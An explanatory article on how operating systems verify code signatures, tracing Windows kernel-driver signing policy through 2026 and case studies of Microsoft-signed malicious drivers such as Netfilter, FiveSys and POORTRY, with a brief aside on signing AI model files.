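# Operating systems that refuse unsigned code: Windows drivers, Apple notarization, Android apps, and whether AI models could be checked the same way

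## How an operating system checks a signature before running code

Code signing attaches a digital signature to a program so that a verifier can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. On most computers and phones, the verifier is part of the operating system. Windows, macOS, iOS and Android all check signatures, and each refuses certain code, or makes it hard to run, when the signature is missing or unacceptable. The platform owner (Microsoft, Apple or Google) sets the rules, which differ a good deal. iOS runs only code signed under a certificate that Apple issued. Android also rejects unsigned apps, but it has long accepted signatures made with keys that developers generated themselves.

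Users download AI models as files too. The programs that load those files, or the sites that host them, could in principle reject any file without an acceptable signature. The benefit would depend on what a signature proves, which is less than many people suppose.

### Hashes, keys and certificates

Signing starts with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or construct a second file that produces the same string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. For a five-byte file containing the word "hello", the hash begins 2cf24dba. If one byte changes, so that the file reads "Hello", the hash begins 185f8db3.

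A hash alone can reveal accidental changes but doesn't protect against attackers, because anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the published hash too. The publisher therefore signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone may have the matching public key. RSA, a common signature scheme, works with remainders, as an example with small numbers shows. In this example, the private key is the exponent 43, the public key is the exponent 3, and both are used with the modulus 85. The first byte of the hash stands in for the whole hash. For "hello", that byte is 2c in hexadecimal, or 44 in decimal. The publisher raises 44 to the 43rd power and divides by 85, and the remainder, 54, is the signature.

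The user's computer receives the file and the number 54. It hashes the file and gets 44. It then cubes 54, divides by 85 and gets a remainder of 44, so the check passes. If someone has changed the file to "Hello" in transit, the hash starts with 18 in hexadecimal, which is 24 in decimal. The signature still yields 44, so the check fails. To pass the check, the attacker needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 85. Trial and error will find one with a modulus this small. With a modulus of some 600 digits, a common size for real keys, nobody has a practical way to find one without the private key.

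Real signatures cover more than one hash. Apple's *TN3126*, a technical note for developers, describes a list with a separate hash for each page of the program (a page is 4,096 bytes in its example) and other hashes for settings and resources such as images. The developer signs the list. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can then check each page as it loads into memory instead of reading the whole program first.

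The user's computer still needs a way to connect a public key with a name. A certificate is a small file that contains a public key and its holder's name, signed by somebody else, usually a certificate authority, which is an organization that checks applicants' identities. The authority's own key may have a certificate from a higher authority, and the chain continues up to a trust anchor, a key or certificate that the computer accepts without further proof because it is already stored there. If any certificate in the chain fails its check, the computer cannot confirm that the key belongs to the named holder.

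Anchors seldom sign programs directly. In *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018) explain that the intermediate links let the root certify a replacement if a thief takes a publisher's key, or even an issuing authority's. They also advise against permanent anchors, because a machine that cannot replace its anchor has no remedy if the matching private key leaks.

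### Three claims, and a fourth that no signature supports

A signature on software may support any of three claims: that the file is unaltered, that a particular party made it, and that someone inspected it.

On Macs, a signature can be used to check whether code has been altered without identifying who signed it. Since the first Macs with Apple's own processors, in November 2020, all code that runs natively on those processors has needed a signature. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of code signing on Macs* (2025), an "ad hoc" signature, which contains hashes but no identity, is enough. It will expose a corrupted file, but an attacker who alters the program can make a new ad hoc signature for it.

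A certificate names the publisher of a file, but a valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed the file. If a thief signs a file with a copied key, the signature still passes the check and the operating system displays the wrong name.

Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* distinguishes signing software from inspecting it. A developer's signature shows that the software has not changed since the developer built and signed it. Notarization, Apple's mostly automated scan of software before distribution, shows that Apple received a copy and found no known malware in it. The scan results in a ticket, which is a list of code hashes signed by Apple. Both claims therefore rely on the same cryptography and differ only in who signed and what the signer did beforehand.

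Code that passes these checks can still be harmful. A publisher with a verified name can write malware or, far more often, leave a dangerous bug in a legitimate program, and a scan for known malware will miss new malware. Cooper and colleagues list among the threats to any signing system a signer who signs malicious code because of a mistake, a dishonest insider or a break-in at the developer's build system. Every later check then passes because the signature is valid. A check at launch also misses code added afterwards. Apple's *Understanding the Code Signature* points out that an attacker can inject unsigned code into a running application through a buffer overflow, a bug in which oversized input spills into neighbouring memory.

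### Where the verifier's trust comes from

Windows relies on outside certificate authorities for ordinary programs. Microsoft maintains a list of acceptable ones, and its *Time Stamping Authenticode Signatures* names SSL.com, DigiCert, Sectigo and GlobalSign among the issuers for Authenticode, Microsoft's signature format. A publisher can choose among these competing firms without asking Microsoft for anything. However, an impostor who deceives any one authority on the list gets a certificate that verifiers everywhere will accept. The authorities also check only the applicants and do not examine their programs.

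On its own systems, Apple issues the certificates that developers use to sign code. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* states that the company verifies the real-world identity of each developer, whether a person or a business, before issuing a certificate. Apple also writes the verifier, installs the trust anchors and reviews the apps in its store, so it can check both the developer and the app, and can later revoke the certificate or withdraw its approval of the app. Microsoft has moved to a similar arrangement for code that runs inside the Windows kernel. Under this arrangement, developers depend on the platform owner's permission, because a developer who is refused a certificate cannot get one from a competitor.

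Android has traditionally used neither. Its developers sign apps with self-signed certificates, which are vouched for only by their own keys and which developers can generate without anyone's help or permission. The Android Open Source Project confirms that the system does not check app certificates against any authority. The phone stores the certificate from the first installation and accepts an update only if the same key signed it, so a stranger cannot push a malicious update to an installed app. But the signature does not protect the first installation. If the user began with a counterfeit, the phone will accept the counterfeiter's updates and reject the genuine ones. The private key is also irreplaceable, unlike a certified key, because no higher authority exists to vouch for a new one.

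### Revocation and timestamps

Keys leak and signers make mistakes, so a signing system needs revocation, a way to withdraw trust later. A revocation takes effect only on machines that receive it. It can target a certificate, a developer's whole signing account or a single file. Revoking a certificate is simple to specify, but legitimate programs signed with the same key may stop working along with the malware. Revoking individual files is more precise, but someone has to identify each one. Windows 11 has a blocklist for kernel drivers, the programs that let Windows communicate with hardware. According to Microsoft's *Device Security in the Windows Security App*, the list covers drivers with known vulnerabilities and drivers signed with certificates that malware authors have used.

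Outside certificate authorities must revoke certificates by set deadlines. Their common rules are written by the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and companies whose software relies on certificates. Encryption Consulting, a security vendor, reports that the rules now limit a code-signing certificate to 460 days, down from 39 months, and require revocation within 24 hours of a confirmed key compromise. Deciding whether a customer's program is malware is much harder than handling a stolen key. At a meeting of the CA/Browser Forum (2026), one participant observed that certificate authorities are not malware experts and may not have time to get outside analysis before the deadline. Microsoft's representative was open to allowing longer investigations, provided there was accountability.

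If a signature became invalid when its certificate expired, every program would stop working within a year or two of its release. A trusted timestamp prevents this. The publisher sends the finished signature to a timestamp authority, an independent service with a reliable clock, which adds the time, signs the combination and returns it. The verifier can then check whether the certificate was valid when the publisher signed, instead of whether it is valid today. Publishers can't supply the time themselves, because a thief with an old key could set the clock back to a date when the certificate was still valid.

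The Eclectic Light Company's *Is that signing certificate still valid?* (2026) describes a third-party Mac installer whose certificate expired in May 2017. The installer remains valid because it carries a timestamp from before that date. The article also describes an Apple update package, signed without a timestamp, that became unusable after its certificate expired in 2019.

Microsoft and Apple describe different rules for timestamped signatures whose certificates are later revoked. By Microsoft's description, a timestamped signature stays valid after the certificate expires or is revoked, provided the certificate was valid at the recorded time. On macOS, a later revocation ends trust even in software with a valid timestamp. If a thief steals a publisher's signing key, the publisher's older releases remain trusted under Microsoft's rule, but so does any malware the thief signed before the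 recorded revocation date. Apple's rule blocks both that malware and the older releases.

### Why the checker needs more privilege than the code

All of this assumes that the check takes place. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, described how a hostile user of a shared computer could modify the operating system and so bypass or suspend its security controls. Signature checks have the same weakness. The enforcement point is the component that checks a signature and can refuse to install, load or run the file. If the code being checked can overwrite that component, or add a trust anchor to its store, the system can no longer reliably refuse it.

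The kernel checks the signatures of ordinary apps, and the processor protects the check by preventing apps from writing to the kernel's memory. This method is old and fairly solid. The memory protection doesn't contain kernel drivers, because they run inside the kernel with the same powers as the code that checks them. Once loaded, a malicious or faulty driver may let an attacker switch off the check for any code loaded later.

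Microsoft moved the signature check for kernel code out of the kernel. *Enable virtualization-based protection of code integrity* describes a design that "assumes the kernel can be compromised". A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, creates an isolated region with more privilege than the kernel, and the check runs there. The hypervisor then blocks the kernel from executing any memory that the check has not approved. New installations of Windows 11 turn the feature on by default on hardware that meets Microsoft's prerequisites.

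Malware that starts before the hypervisor could still tamper with the protected environment while it is being set up. Secure Boot, an industry standard, addresses this by having the firmware, the built-in software that runs first, check each piece of boot software before loading it. According to Microsoft, the firmware holds one list of trusted signers and file hashes and another of revoked ones, and an item on both lists is blocked. Changing either list requires an update signed with an authorized key or someone physically at the machine using the firmware menus. The chain of checks begins with keys that the manufacturer installs at the factory. Secure Boot guards against hostile software much better than against the machine's owner, who may have legitimate reasons to turn it off, since some graphics cards and some versions of Linux require this.

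These trust anchors can also expire. The Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 began to expire in June 2026, and *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported in October that all four had lapsed. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that computers without the 2023 replacements still start and run normally but can no longer receive new boot protections, including additions to the revoked list. These computers therefore continue to accept boot software that Microsoft has since stopped trusting.

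### Questions to put to a signing scheme

Signing schemes that look alike can differ greatly in what they stop. Five questions bring out the differences:

- Who signs? An attacker has to rob, deceive or become that party.
- What did the signer check beforehand: a name, the contents of the file, or nothing at all?
- Where does refusal happen? It may come at the store, at installation, at first launch or on loading into the kernel, and the code may or may not be able to reach the component that refuses it.
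- Who can override the refusal? A user with one click is a very different safeguard from a platform owner who allows no exceptions.
- How does anyone withdraw trust later, how soon does the withdrawal reach the machines that need it, and how much honest software stops working as a result?

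## How Windows came to require Microsoft's signature on drivers

Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007, was the first version of Windows to refuse unsigned kernel drivers, though only in its 64-bit editions. The rule, described in Microsoft's *Driver Signing*, also covers later 64-bit versions. It did not require the signature to be Microsoft's, and many publishers signed their own drivers with certificates from outside authorities. Microsoft has since taken over the signing in stages, and in April 2026 it began to withdraw trust from drivers that publishers had signed themselves, apart from a list of exceptions.

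### Cross-signing

Publishers had two ways to meet the Vista rule. One was to run Microsoft's hardware tests and send in the driver with the results, and Microsoft then signed it with a key that only it held. *Back Doors for Cross-Signed Drivers*, a 2018 analysis on Geoff Chappell's website, points out that Microsoft had no tests for many sorts of driver, so their publishers could not get this signature. They used the second way, cross-signing.

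Cross-signing added a link to the ordinary certificate chain. A publisher bought a code-signing certificate from an outside authority, and Microsoft issued that authority a cross-certificate certifying its key. The publisher signed the driver with its own private key and used both certificates to connect the signature to a Microsoft root certificate, even though nobody at Microsoft had seen the driver.

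Microsoft checked the authorities and the authorities checked the publishers' identities, but nobody had to examine the code. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026), Microsoft's announcement that it would stop trusting these drivers, concedes that the scheme gave "zero assurances" about their security or compatibility. The identity checks varied in strictness. Every publisher also had to guard a private key that could be used to put code into the kernel of other people's computers. Some guarded theirs badly, and malware circulated with the signatures of legitimate companies.

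### The 2016 rule and its exceptions

In April 2015 Microsoft announced that publishers would have to send all new kernel drivers for Windows 10 to its online portal for signing. Microsoft (2016) said that Windows did not enforce the rule at first because of "technical and ecosystem readiness issues". *Back Doors for Cross-Signed Drivers* instead reports that the first release of Windows 10 enforced nearly the same rule and that the next, version 1511, quietly relaxed it. In either case, Windows enforced the rule from version 1607, released in the summer of 2016.

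Even then, cross-signed drivers still loaded on many machines. Microsoft exempted any PC upgraded to version 1607 from an earlier release, and any PC with Secure Boot turned off. It also exempted drivers signed with a certificate issued before 29 July 2015, the day Windows 10 came out, even on a fresh installation with Secure Boot on.

The cut-off depended on the certificate's date, regardless of the driver's age. A publisher that bought a three-year certificate in June 2015 could use it to sign a new driver in 2017, and Windows would load that driver even though Microsoft had never seen it. Malware authors later exploited this exemption.

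Blocking a driver that Windows needs to start could leave a computer unable to boot, so version 1607 let these drivers load. A separate component, the Program Compatibility Assistant, then removed them. Microsoft said later versions would block them outright.

The rule could also be bypassed through the registry, the Windows settings database. *Driver Signing Details Emerge* (2016), a summary by OSR, a consultancy that specializes in Windows drivers, reported that a registry setting would let testers load cross-signed drivers with Secure Boot on. *Back Doors for Cross-Signed Drivers* later documented four registry values with this effect, none of which Microsoft had made public. Malware with administrator rights could set one of them, install a cross-signed driver and wait for the next restart. Windows reads these values before the kernel has loaded, so the kernel's own protections against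 tampering start too late to help. The best defence was a stricter code integrity policy, which an administrator could install.

Publishers have been unable to make new cross-signatures since 2021. Entrust's *Windows kernel mode signing changes and customer requirements for kernel signing*, a customer notice from a certificate authority, states that Microsoft has been the only provider of kernel-mode signatures since then. All the old certificates have expired, but Waxman acknowledged in March 2026 that the Windows kernel still broadly trusted drivers signed with them. Microsoft's documentation had suggested a stricter policy. A table in *Driver signing offerings* says that, starting with version 1809, Windows 10 no longer accepts drivers cross-signed with certificates based on SHA-1, an older hash function.

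### What Microsoft checks before it signs

A publisher can now get Microsoft's signature through full WHCP certification or attestation signing. Both require a Windows Hardware Dev Center account with at least one extended validation (EV) certificate, which an outside authority issues after stricter identity checks than for an ordinary certificate. The publisher can sign individual submissions with an ordinary certificate registered to the account, but Microsoft strongly recommends using the EV certificate each time.

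WHCP certification examines the driver as well as the publisher. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, the publisher creates an entry for the product in the portal, then itself runs the tests that Microsoft's Hardware Lab Kit prescribes for that type of device. The tests cover reliability, security, power efficiency and compliance with industry standards. The publisher uploads the results with the driver. Microsoft checks the results, vets the publisher's identity and scans the submission for malware. If it finds no problems, Microsoft signs the driver with its own certificate, and the publisher can distribute the driver through Windows Update or the publisher's website.

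Attestation signing leaves out the hardware tests. Microsoft's *Attestation sign Windows drivers* demonstrates the procedure with a sample driver called Echo. The publisher puts these files into one archive:

- Echo.sys, the driver itself.
- Echo.inf, the installation instructions.
- Echo.pdb, the debugging symbols, which Microsoft's crash analysis tools need.
- A catalog file, which Microsoft uses only to verify the company.

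The publisher signs the archive with its EV certificate and uploads it. Microsoft then signs the driver, overwriting the publisher's signature if there is one, and replaces the catalog with a new one that it has signed. *Attestation signing of Windows device driver*, a developer's account on billauer.co.il, says the signed driver is typically ready in about 10 minutes.

An attestation signature therefore shows that the file has not changed since Microsoft signed it and that an account with a verified identity submitted it. Microsoft's documentation says that such a driver is not "Windows Certified" and that the signature gives no assurance about compatibility or functionality.

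Desktop versions of Windows have nevertheless accepted Microsoft's signature whether or not the driver passed the tests. *Back Doors for Cross-Signed Drivers* found that both kinds of signature named the same signer, "Microsoft Windows Hardware Compatibility Publisher", and that only a code inside the certificate reliably distinguished them. Since its 2016 release, Windows Server has loaded only portal-signed drivers that have passed the tests. Some malware authors obtained verified accounts and got drivers for desktop Windows signed without testing.

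In March 2023, Microsoft announced in *Updated Attestation Signed Driver Publication Requirements* (Garrettd, 2023) that Windows Update would no longer distribute attestation-signed drivers to the general public. Publishers could still offer these drivers on their own websites, and Windows would treat them as before.

Microsoft now describes attestation signing as "for testing purposes only", which is strange because ordinary PCs accept the signature. The phrase fits Microsoft's separate preproduction signature much better, since drivers signed with it load only on machines that someone has deliberately set up to trust it.

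The automated checks have become stricter for both routes. *Driver Isolation Ruleset Changes for WHCP and Attestation Submissions* (Cymoki, 2025) announced tougher validation of driver packages from late 2025. Until February 2026, Microsoft also signed every file in a submitted package, including files that the installation instructions never mentioned, so a publisher could get Microsoft's signature on a file that the driver did not need. Under the policy set out in *HDC is changing the policy on signing unreferenced files in driver packages* (Cymoki, 2026), the portal returns such files unsigned.

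By the summer of 2026, according to a Microsoft update reposted as *WinHEC Driver Quality Initiative updates for Windows 11*, the portal was also checking submissions against a list of files known to cause problems before signing them. That check previously came at publication. Another reposted notice, *Windows 11 driver signing will require SBOMs and VEX statements*, says that from March 2027, submissions for recent versions of Windows will need an inventory of the driver's software components and a statement about whether attackers could exploit known vulnerabilities in them.

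### The Windows Driver Policy of April 2026

The new policy arrived with the April 2026 update for Windows Server 2025 and for Windows 11 versions 24H2, 25H2 and 26H1. Microsoft says all future versions of both systems will enforce it. Where the policy is in force, the kernel loads drivers that have passed through WHCP but blocks older cross-signed drivers unless they are on an allow list. The list covers specific drivers and publishers, and Microsoft compiled it from two years of usage data, including billions of records of drivers loading.

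After the update, each machine starts in evaluation mode, in which Windows lets every cross-signed driver load but records those that the policy would block. Windows starts enforcing the policy after 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on a server) if no such driver has loaded in that time. If one does load, both counters return to zero.

Waxman writes that evaluation mode protects legitimate but less frequent uses of old drivers, but it can do so only when those uses come often enough to reset the counters. A PC used for eight hours a day reaches 100 hours in twelve and a half working days. Suppose a laboratory uses such a PC to run an old instrument whose cross-signed driver is not on the allow list. If the driver loads every morning, it keeps resetting the counters and the policy stays in evaluation mode. If the driver loads only once a month, when staff connect the instrument, the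 PC may complete its evaluation between two uses, and the driver will then fail the next time they need it.

The reset rule also helps some attackers. Malware that regularly loads an unlisted cross-signed driver during evaluation will keep resetting the counters, so the machine will never reach enforcement.

Once enforcement begins, it continues across restarts, but resetting or reinstalling Windows returns the machine to evaluation mode. Windows shows a notice when it blocks a driver and records the event in a log. The user may find that a printer or network adapter has stopped working, or that a program that depends on the driver will not start. Microsoft advises looking for a newer driver, first through Windows Update and then on the manufacturer's website, which is little help if the manufacturer has gone out of business.

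Organizations whose drivers are confidential or used only internally can instead write a policy for App Control for Business, a Windows feature that restricts which software may run, and name an additional signer that the kernel should trust. Normally an App Control policy can only tighten the kernel's rules. To loosen them, the organization must sign the policy under an authority in the machine's Secure Boot Platform Key or Key Exchange Key, the firmware entries that govern changes to Secure Boot's lists of trusted and revoked software. The policy works only on machines whose firmware recognizes that authority. This suits a company that manages its own firmware keys, but someone who buys a PC in a shop will not usually hold the private half of those keys.

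Other users must either accept the whole policy or turn it off, because Windows has no setting to exempt a single driver. To turn it off, the user disables Secure Boot in the firmware menus, deletes the policy files from the boot partition and a Windows system folder, and restarts. The user can then turn Secure Boot back on, and Windows will again load signed drivers that lack WHCP certification. Microsoft requires these manual steps so that malware with administrator rights cannot carry them out. This prevents the kind of shortcut that the registry values had provided.

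Microsoft did not make clear how the policy affects attestation signing. Neither Waxman's announcement nor the policy's support page mentions it, and both state that drivers must go through WHCP. Developers noticed the omission at once, in a forum thread called *Advancing Windows driver security + The Windows Driver Policy*. Windows probably still accepts attestation-signed drivers. Microsoft's current documentation still lists attestation signing as an option for Windows 10 and later desktop versions, and says the signature indicates that Windows trusts the driver. The announcement was also specifically about cross-signed drivers. If so, the policy ends an old way of getting drivers into the kernel but still allows new drivers that have not passed hardware tests.

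Microsoft does not appear to have published how many machines now enforce the policy. Outsiders would find the number hard to estimate, because each machine switches over at its own time and some never will. A user can check a single machine with a short command. In November 2026, Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* introduced a preview of a simpler test, which reports whether a PC meets eight security requirements, including one for "Windows-certified drivers". Microsoft plans to make it generally available in 2027.

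Microsoft is also trying to reduce how much outside code needs kernel access. A faulty program outside the kernel is much less likely to crash the whole computer, whoever signed it. Microsoft's *Raising the bar together. Introducing the Driver Quality Initiative at WinHEC 2026* (2026) describes a plan to move hardware makers either to drivers that run outside the kernel or to general-purpose drivers that Microsoft writes itself. Security products have also relied on kernel drivers, but Microsoft's *What's next* announced in November 2026 that Windows 11 now lets them monitor files and processes, and block suspicious activity, from outside the kernel. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to ship products that use this before the end of the year, and CrowdStrike planned to follow in early 2027.

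### The account suspensions of spring 2026

Since Microsoft became the only signer, a publisher without a working Microsoft account has had no ordinary way to release a new kernel driver to the public. Several well-known software projects ended up in this position in spring 2026.

*Action Required* (NatachaC, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Hardware Dev Center blog, announced that from 16 October 2025 the company would require identity verification from every hardware partner that had not completed it since April 2024. The account's primary contact had to provide a passport, driver's license or other national identification with a name matching the one on the account. The contact also needed an individual work email address, not a group address. Partners had 30 days from the request to comply, and Microsoft would suspend those who failed.

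Mounir Idrassi, who develops the disk encryption program VeraCrypt, reported at the end of March 2026 that Microsoft had closed his account without warning or explanation. Linuxiac's *VeraCrypt Developer Says Microsoft Terminated Windows Signing Account* notes that he had used the account for years to sign VeraCrypt's Windows drivers and its bootloader, the code that runs before Windows starts. When he tried to reach Microsoft, he received only automated replies.

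Jason Donenfeld, the creator of the virtual private network (VPN) software WireGuard, was about to release the first major update to its Windows version in four years when he found he could not get the driver signed. The VPN company Windscribe said it had been trying to recover its account for more than a month. CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Bans Developer Accounts of High-Profile Open-Source Projects* reports that the memory-testing tool MemTest86 was also affected. The developers could still update their Mac and Linux versions. Microsoft's notice barred new submissions from the suspended accounts but did not mention withdrawing existing signatures, so the immediate harm was to updates, including any security fixes users might need.

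One message from Microsoft said that no appeals were available. Donenfeld found that he could appeal by filing a support ticket, but this required an account in good standing. He got around this through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and completed the identity check immediately. heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard* reports that Microsoft then told him the appeal could take up to 60 days. Donenfeld asked what would have happened if attackers had been exploiting a critical flaw in WireGuard during that time.

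The complaints spread on social media, and Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, helped bring them to the attention of Pavan Davuluri, who runs Microsoft's Windows and devices division. Davuluri said Microsoft had sent emails and reminders and displayed banners, but would review how it communicated such changes. His colleague Scott Hanselman was less apologetic. He told critics that sometimes the answer was just to check their email and verify their accounts, according to Windows Central's *Not every 'WTF micro$oft' moment is a slam dunk*. Heise online plausibly suggested that people who write only software may have missed the messages because they don't think of themselves as members of a "Windows Hardware Program", and may have taken the emails for a mistake.

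Microsoft unblocked Donenfeld's account a day after the online discussion caught its attention, according to his 10 April announcement of the delayed update, *WireGuardNT v0.11 and WireGuard for Windows v0.6 Released* (Donenfeld, 2026). He attributed the suspension to a bureaucratic process that had got out of hand and wrote that there had been no conspiracy. Microsoft also promised to restore VeraCrypt's account. On 13 April, it added a temporary fast-track process for other suspended partners. Windows Central's *Microsoft responds to developer backlash after account termination* describes the process as open to partners who could resolve their outstanding compliance problems.

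Less prominent developers had mixed results. In *Locked out of Microsoft Partner Center driver submission page*, a thread on OSR's forum, a developer who had maintained his company's PCI card drivers for many years wrote that the company's administrator had completed the verification but the portal still denied access. Microsoft eventually reinstated him. Another developer in the thread contacted a Microsoft employee on X and could sign drivers again a few hours later. A third used the special reinstatement form and got his identity verified, but then had to request access to the hardware portal separately, and support staff there told him that his account was not verified.

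Some problems continued after the spring. On 22 June, Friedler (2026) posted *Hardware Developer Program dashboard "Access restricted"* on a Microsoft support forum, asking for help because his company could not submit drivers for attestation signing. The company's verification status was "Authorized" and its EV certificate was active, but the portal showed the account as deactivated.

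## Malicious drivers that carried valid signatures

In 2021, security companies began to find malicious drivers that carried Microsoft's signature. Criminals had obtained accounts in the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program (WHCP) and submitted their drivers, which Microsoft signed and returned, so they didn't need to steal its key. Group-IB, a security company, linked more than 620 signed drivers, 80 certificates and 60 WHCP accounts to malicious campaigns between 2020 and early 2025. By early 2025, Microsoft's portal had overtaken cross-signing as the usual source of signatures for such malware.

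### Netfilter and FiveSys

In June 2021, an alert system at the German security company G DATA flagged a driver named Netfilter. The driver had Microsoft's signature, so the analysts first suspected a false alarm. G DATA's *Microsoft signed a malicious Netfilter rootkit* (2021) reports that it was a rootkit, malware that hides inside the operating system. Netfilter fetched a list of internet addresses from a server and redirected the victim's traffic for those addresses to another machine. It could also add a root certificate to the computer's trusted store and update itself. The oldest samples were signed in March 2021.

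Microsoft's *Investigating and Mitigating Malicious Drivers* (2021) confirmed that someone had submitted the drivers through WHCP and said there was no evidence that the signing certificate had leaked. Microsoft suspended the account. It believed the attacker wanted to disguise players' locations to cheat at games in China, and possibly to take over other players' accounts.

That October, the security company Bitdefender described a second case, a rootkit called FiveSys. *Digitally-Signed Rootkits are Back*, by Istrate, Biro and colleagues, reported that FiveSys sent victims' web traffic through the attackers' server and installed a root certificate so that the browser would not warn about the interception. FiveSys also spread only in China, and the researchers assumed that it stole game passwords and hijacked in-game purchases. It had its own blocklist, with 68 entries for stolen or leaked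 signatures, which it used to keep rival gangs' drivers off the machine.

Bitdefender had seen parts of FiveSys since late 2020. Istrate and colleagues suggested that Microsoft's signing requirement had drawn malware authors to the portal. Earlier rootkits had mostly used certificates stolen from legitimate companies, so their signatures at least identified the company that had been robbed, whereas a signature from the portal identifies Microsoft regardless of who wrote the driver.

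### POORTRY and STONESTOP

In December 2022, the security companies Mandiant, SentinelOne and Sophos published reports on two programs that attackers used to shut down security software. Mandiant had named them STONESTOP and POORTRY. The attackers included ransomware gangs, and the victims were in many industries.

STONESTOP is an ordinary program that installs POORTRY, a kernel driver, and sends it commands. According to SentinelOne's *Driving Through Defenses*, STONESTOP starts with a list of security programs to kill. It looks up the number Windows has assigned to each one that is running and passes the number to POORTRY, which ends the program from inside the kernel. STONESTOP repeats this in an endless loop, so POORTRY soon ends any security program that restarts. Before accepting commands, the driver exchanges a series of agreed values with STONESTOP, which makes it hard for anyone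 else to reuse the driver.

SentinelOne found three versions. Microsoft had signed the second and third but not the first, and the third could also delete and overwrite files. The attackers had broken into telecommunications, outsourcing and financial companies, among others. In some cases they wanted to perform SIM swaps, which transfer a victim's phone number to a criminal's phone. A separate group used a similar driver before deploying Hive ransomware against a medical organization.

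Sophos found the driver in an attack that it linked to Cuba, another ransomware group. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes eleven related drivers signed with certificates from Microsoft, the chip company NVIDIA and two Chinese companies. NVIDIA's certificate had leaked after a break-in. One Microsoft-signed driver had the same internal build time, to the second, as drivers signed with the Chinese companies' certificates, so the attackers had apparently obtained several signatures for the same program.

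Sophos concluded that the attackers were "moving up the trust pyramid" from dubious certificates to Microsoft's, but the dates in its own list fit a less orderly progression. Three Microsoft-signed drivers reached VirusTotal, a public collection of suspicious files, in August 2022, and the samples signed by NVIDIA and one of the Chinese companies followed in September. The attackers may have used whatever signature was available, although upload dates can lag well behind signing dates.

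### How researchers traced the signatures

The Microsoft-signed versions of POORTRY named only "Microsoft Windows Hardware Compatibility Publisher" as their signer. According to Fletch's *I Solemnly Swear My Driver Is Up to No Good*, a digest of Mandiant's report, many legitimate drivers were signed with the same certificate. Mandiant therefore concluded with high confidence that POORTRY had gone through Microsoft's normal process.

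The signature also contains a field that records who submitted the driver. SentinelOne read this field with code from Microsoft and found two companies, including Luck Bigger Technology. Ars Technica's *Microsoft signing keys keep getting hijacked* (2023) reports that Mandiant found at least nine organization names, on several malware families that different groups used. Mandiant judged that the attackers had used illicitly obtained EV certificates to submit drivers for attestation signing, which doesn't require hardware tests.

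Attestation signing left Microsoft with two main safeguards, an identity check that it had largely delegated to the certificate authorities and its own malware scan. Both failed here. The Microsoft-signed drivers that Sophos examined were all packed, meaning a tool had scrambled their code to make analysis difficult. Some honest publishers pack their programs to deter copying, but they seldom pack drivers, so Microsoft could have treated packing as grounds for a closer look.

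### Evidence for a paid signing service

SentinelOne suspected that a supplier was getting drivers signed and selling them. Two unrelated groups had used drivers that worked in much the same way, which suggested that the same developer had written them. Each group could instead have broken into a legitimate driver maker and used its account. SentinelOne thought this less likely because publishers must keep the private keys for EV certificates on physical devices, which makes the keys hard to steal remotely. That argument is weaker if the attacker is an insider or registers a company under a false identity.

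Mandiant's report called the trade "Malicious Driver Signing as a Service", and *I Solemnly Swear My Driver Is Up to No Good*, Exclusive Networks' digest of the report, describes a lucrative underground market. Later evidence supports this. Group-IB found that apparently unrelated gangs shared certificates and WHCP accounts, and by 2025 it had identified at least ten sellers of EV certificates. Some sellers also offered Microsoft-signed drivers that could disable security products. In one case, a gang registered fake companies in the United States and Britain, obtained EV certificates in their names and sold the certificates for $260 to $15,000 each.

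Before issuing an EV certificate, an authority must confirm that the company exists, has an address and a listed telephone number, and has operated for at least three years or can supply a letter from a bank, lawyer or accountant. Group-IB writes that most of this is paperwork in practice, often with no human contact beyond a phone call. It investigated one company that had no working website or other public presence, and whose signature had appeared on malicious drivers within two months of its founding.

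Criminals have also sold access to Microsoft's other signing services. In May 2026, Microsoft disrupted a malware-signing business that had abused Microsoft's Artifact Signing system, according to *Fox Tempest Takedown* (Pentest_Sarah, 2026), a post on a security forum.

### Microsoft's response in December 2022

Microsoft's *ADV220005*, the security advisory on the POORTRY drivers, attributed the problem to several developer accounts and said that nobody had broken into Microsoft's systems. One of the submitters tried to submit another malicious driver on 29 September 2022, which led Microsoft to suspend the accounts in early October. The three security companies reported the problem to Microsoft on 19 October.

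Suspending an account prevents new signatures but leaves the old ones working. Four more Microsoft-signed variants reached VirusTotal in late October, after the suspensions, and Sophos found one of them in an attack. Microsoft announced the revocation on 13 December, almost two months after the researchers' report. It also added detections to Defender, its antivirus program, and promised long-term changes to the partner program, similar to a promise it had made after Netfilter.

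### The second wave, July 2023

Sophos kept searching and soon found many more drivers. Brandt, in *Microsoft Revokes Malicious Drivers in Patch Tuesday Culling*, counted 133, some dating back to April 2021. They fell into two groups:

| Signature | Drivers that disable security software | Rootkits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Other companies | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| None | 0 | 16 | 16 |
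| Total | 81 | 52 | 133 |

The developers of these 133 drivers often wrote one parent driver and ran it through packing tools to produce variants to submit, sometimes dozens of them. Each variant had a different hash, so blocking one file would not have blocked the others. Most of the rootkits could monitor network traffic, and several that Microsoft signed appeared to descend from malware families it already knew about, including Netfilter and FiveSys.

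Trend Micro found a malicious driver signed by Microsoft, which it attributed to the group behind FiveSys. Once loaded, the driver downloaded other drivers that Microsoft had never seen, copied them into kernel memory and started them itself. Windows did not check them because its own driver loader was not involved. One of these drivers shut down Defender, and another redirected web traffic. Group-IB later found that about 32% of the malicious drivers in its collection were loaders of some kind. Memory integrity, Windows' hypervisor-based check on kernel code, should prevent drivers from running code this way.

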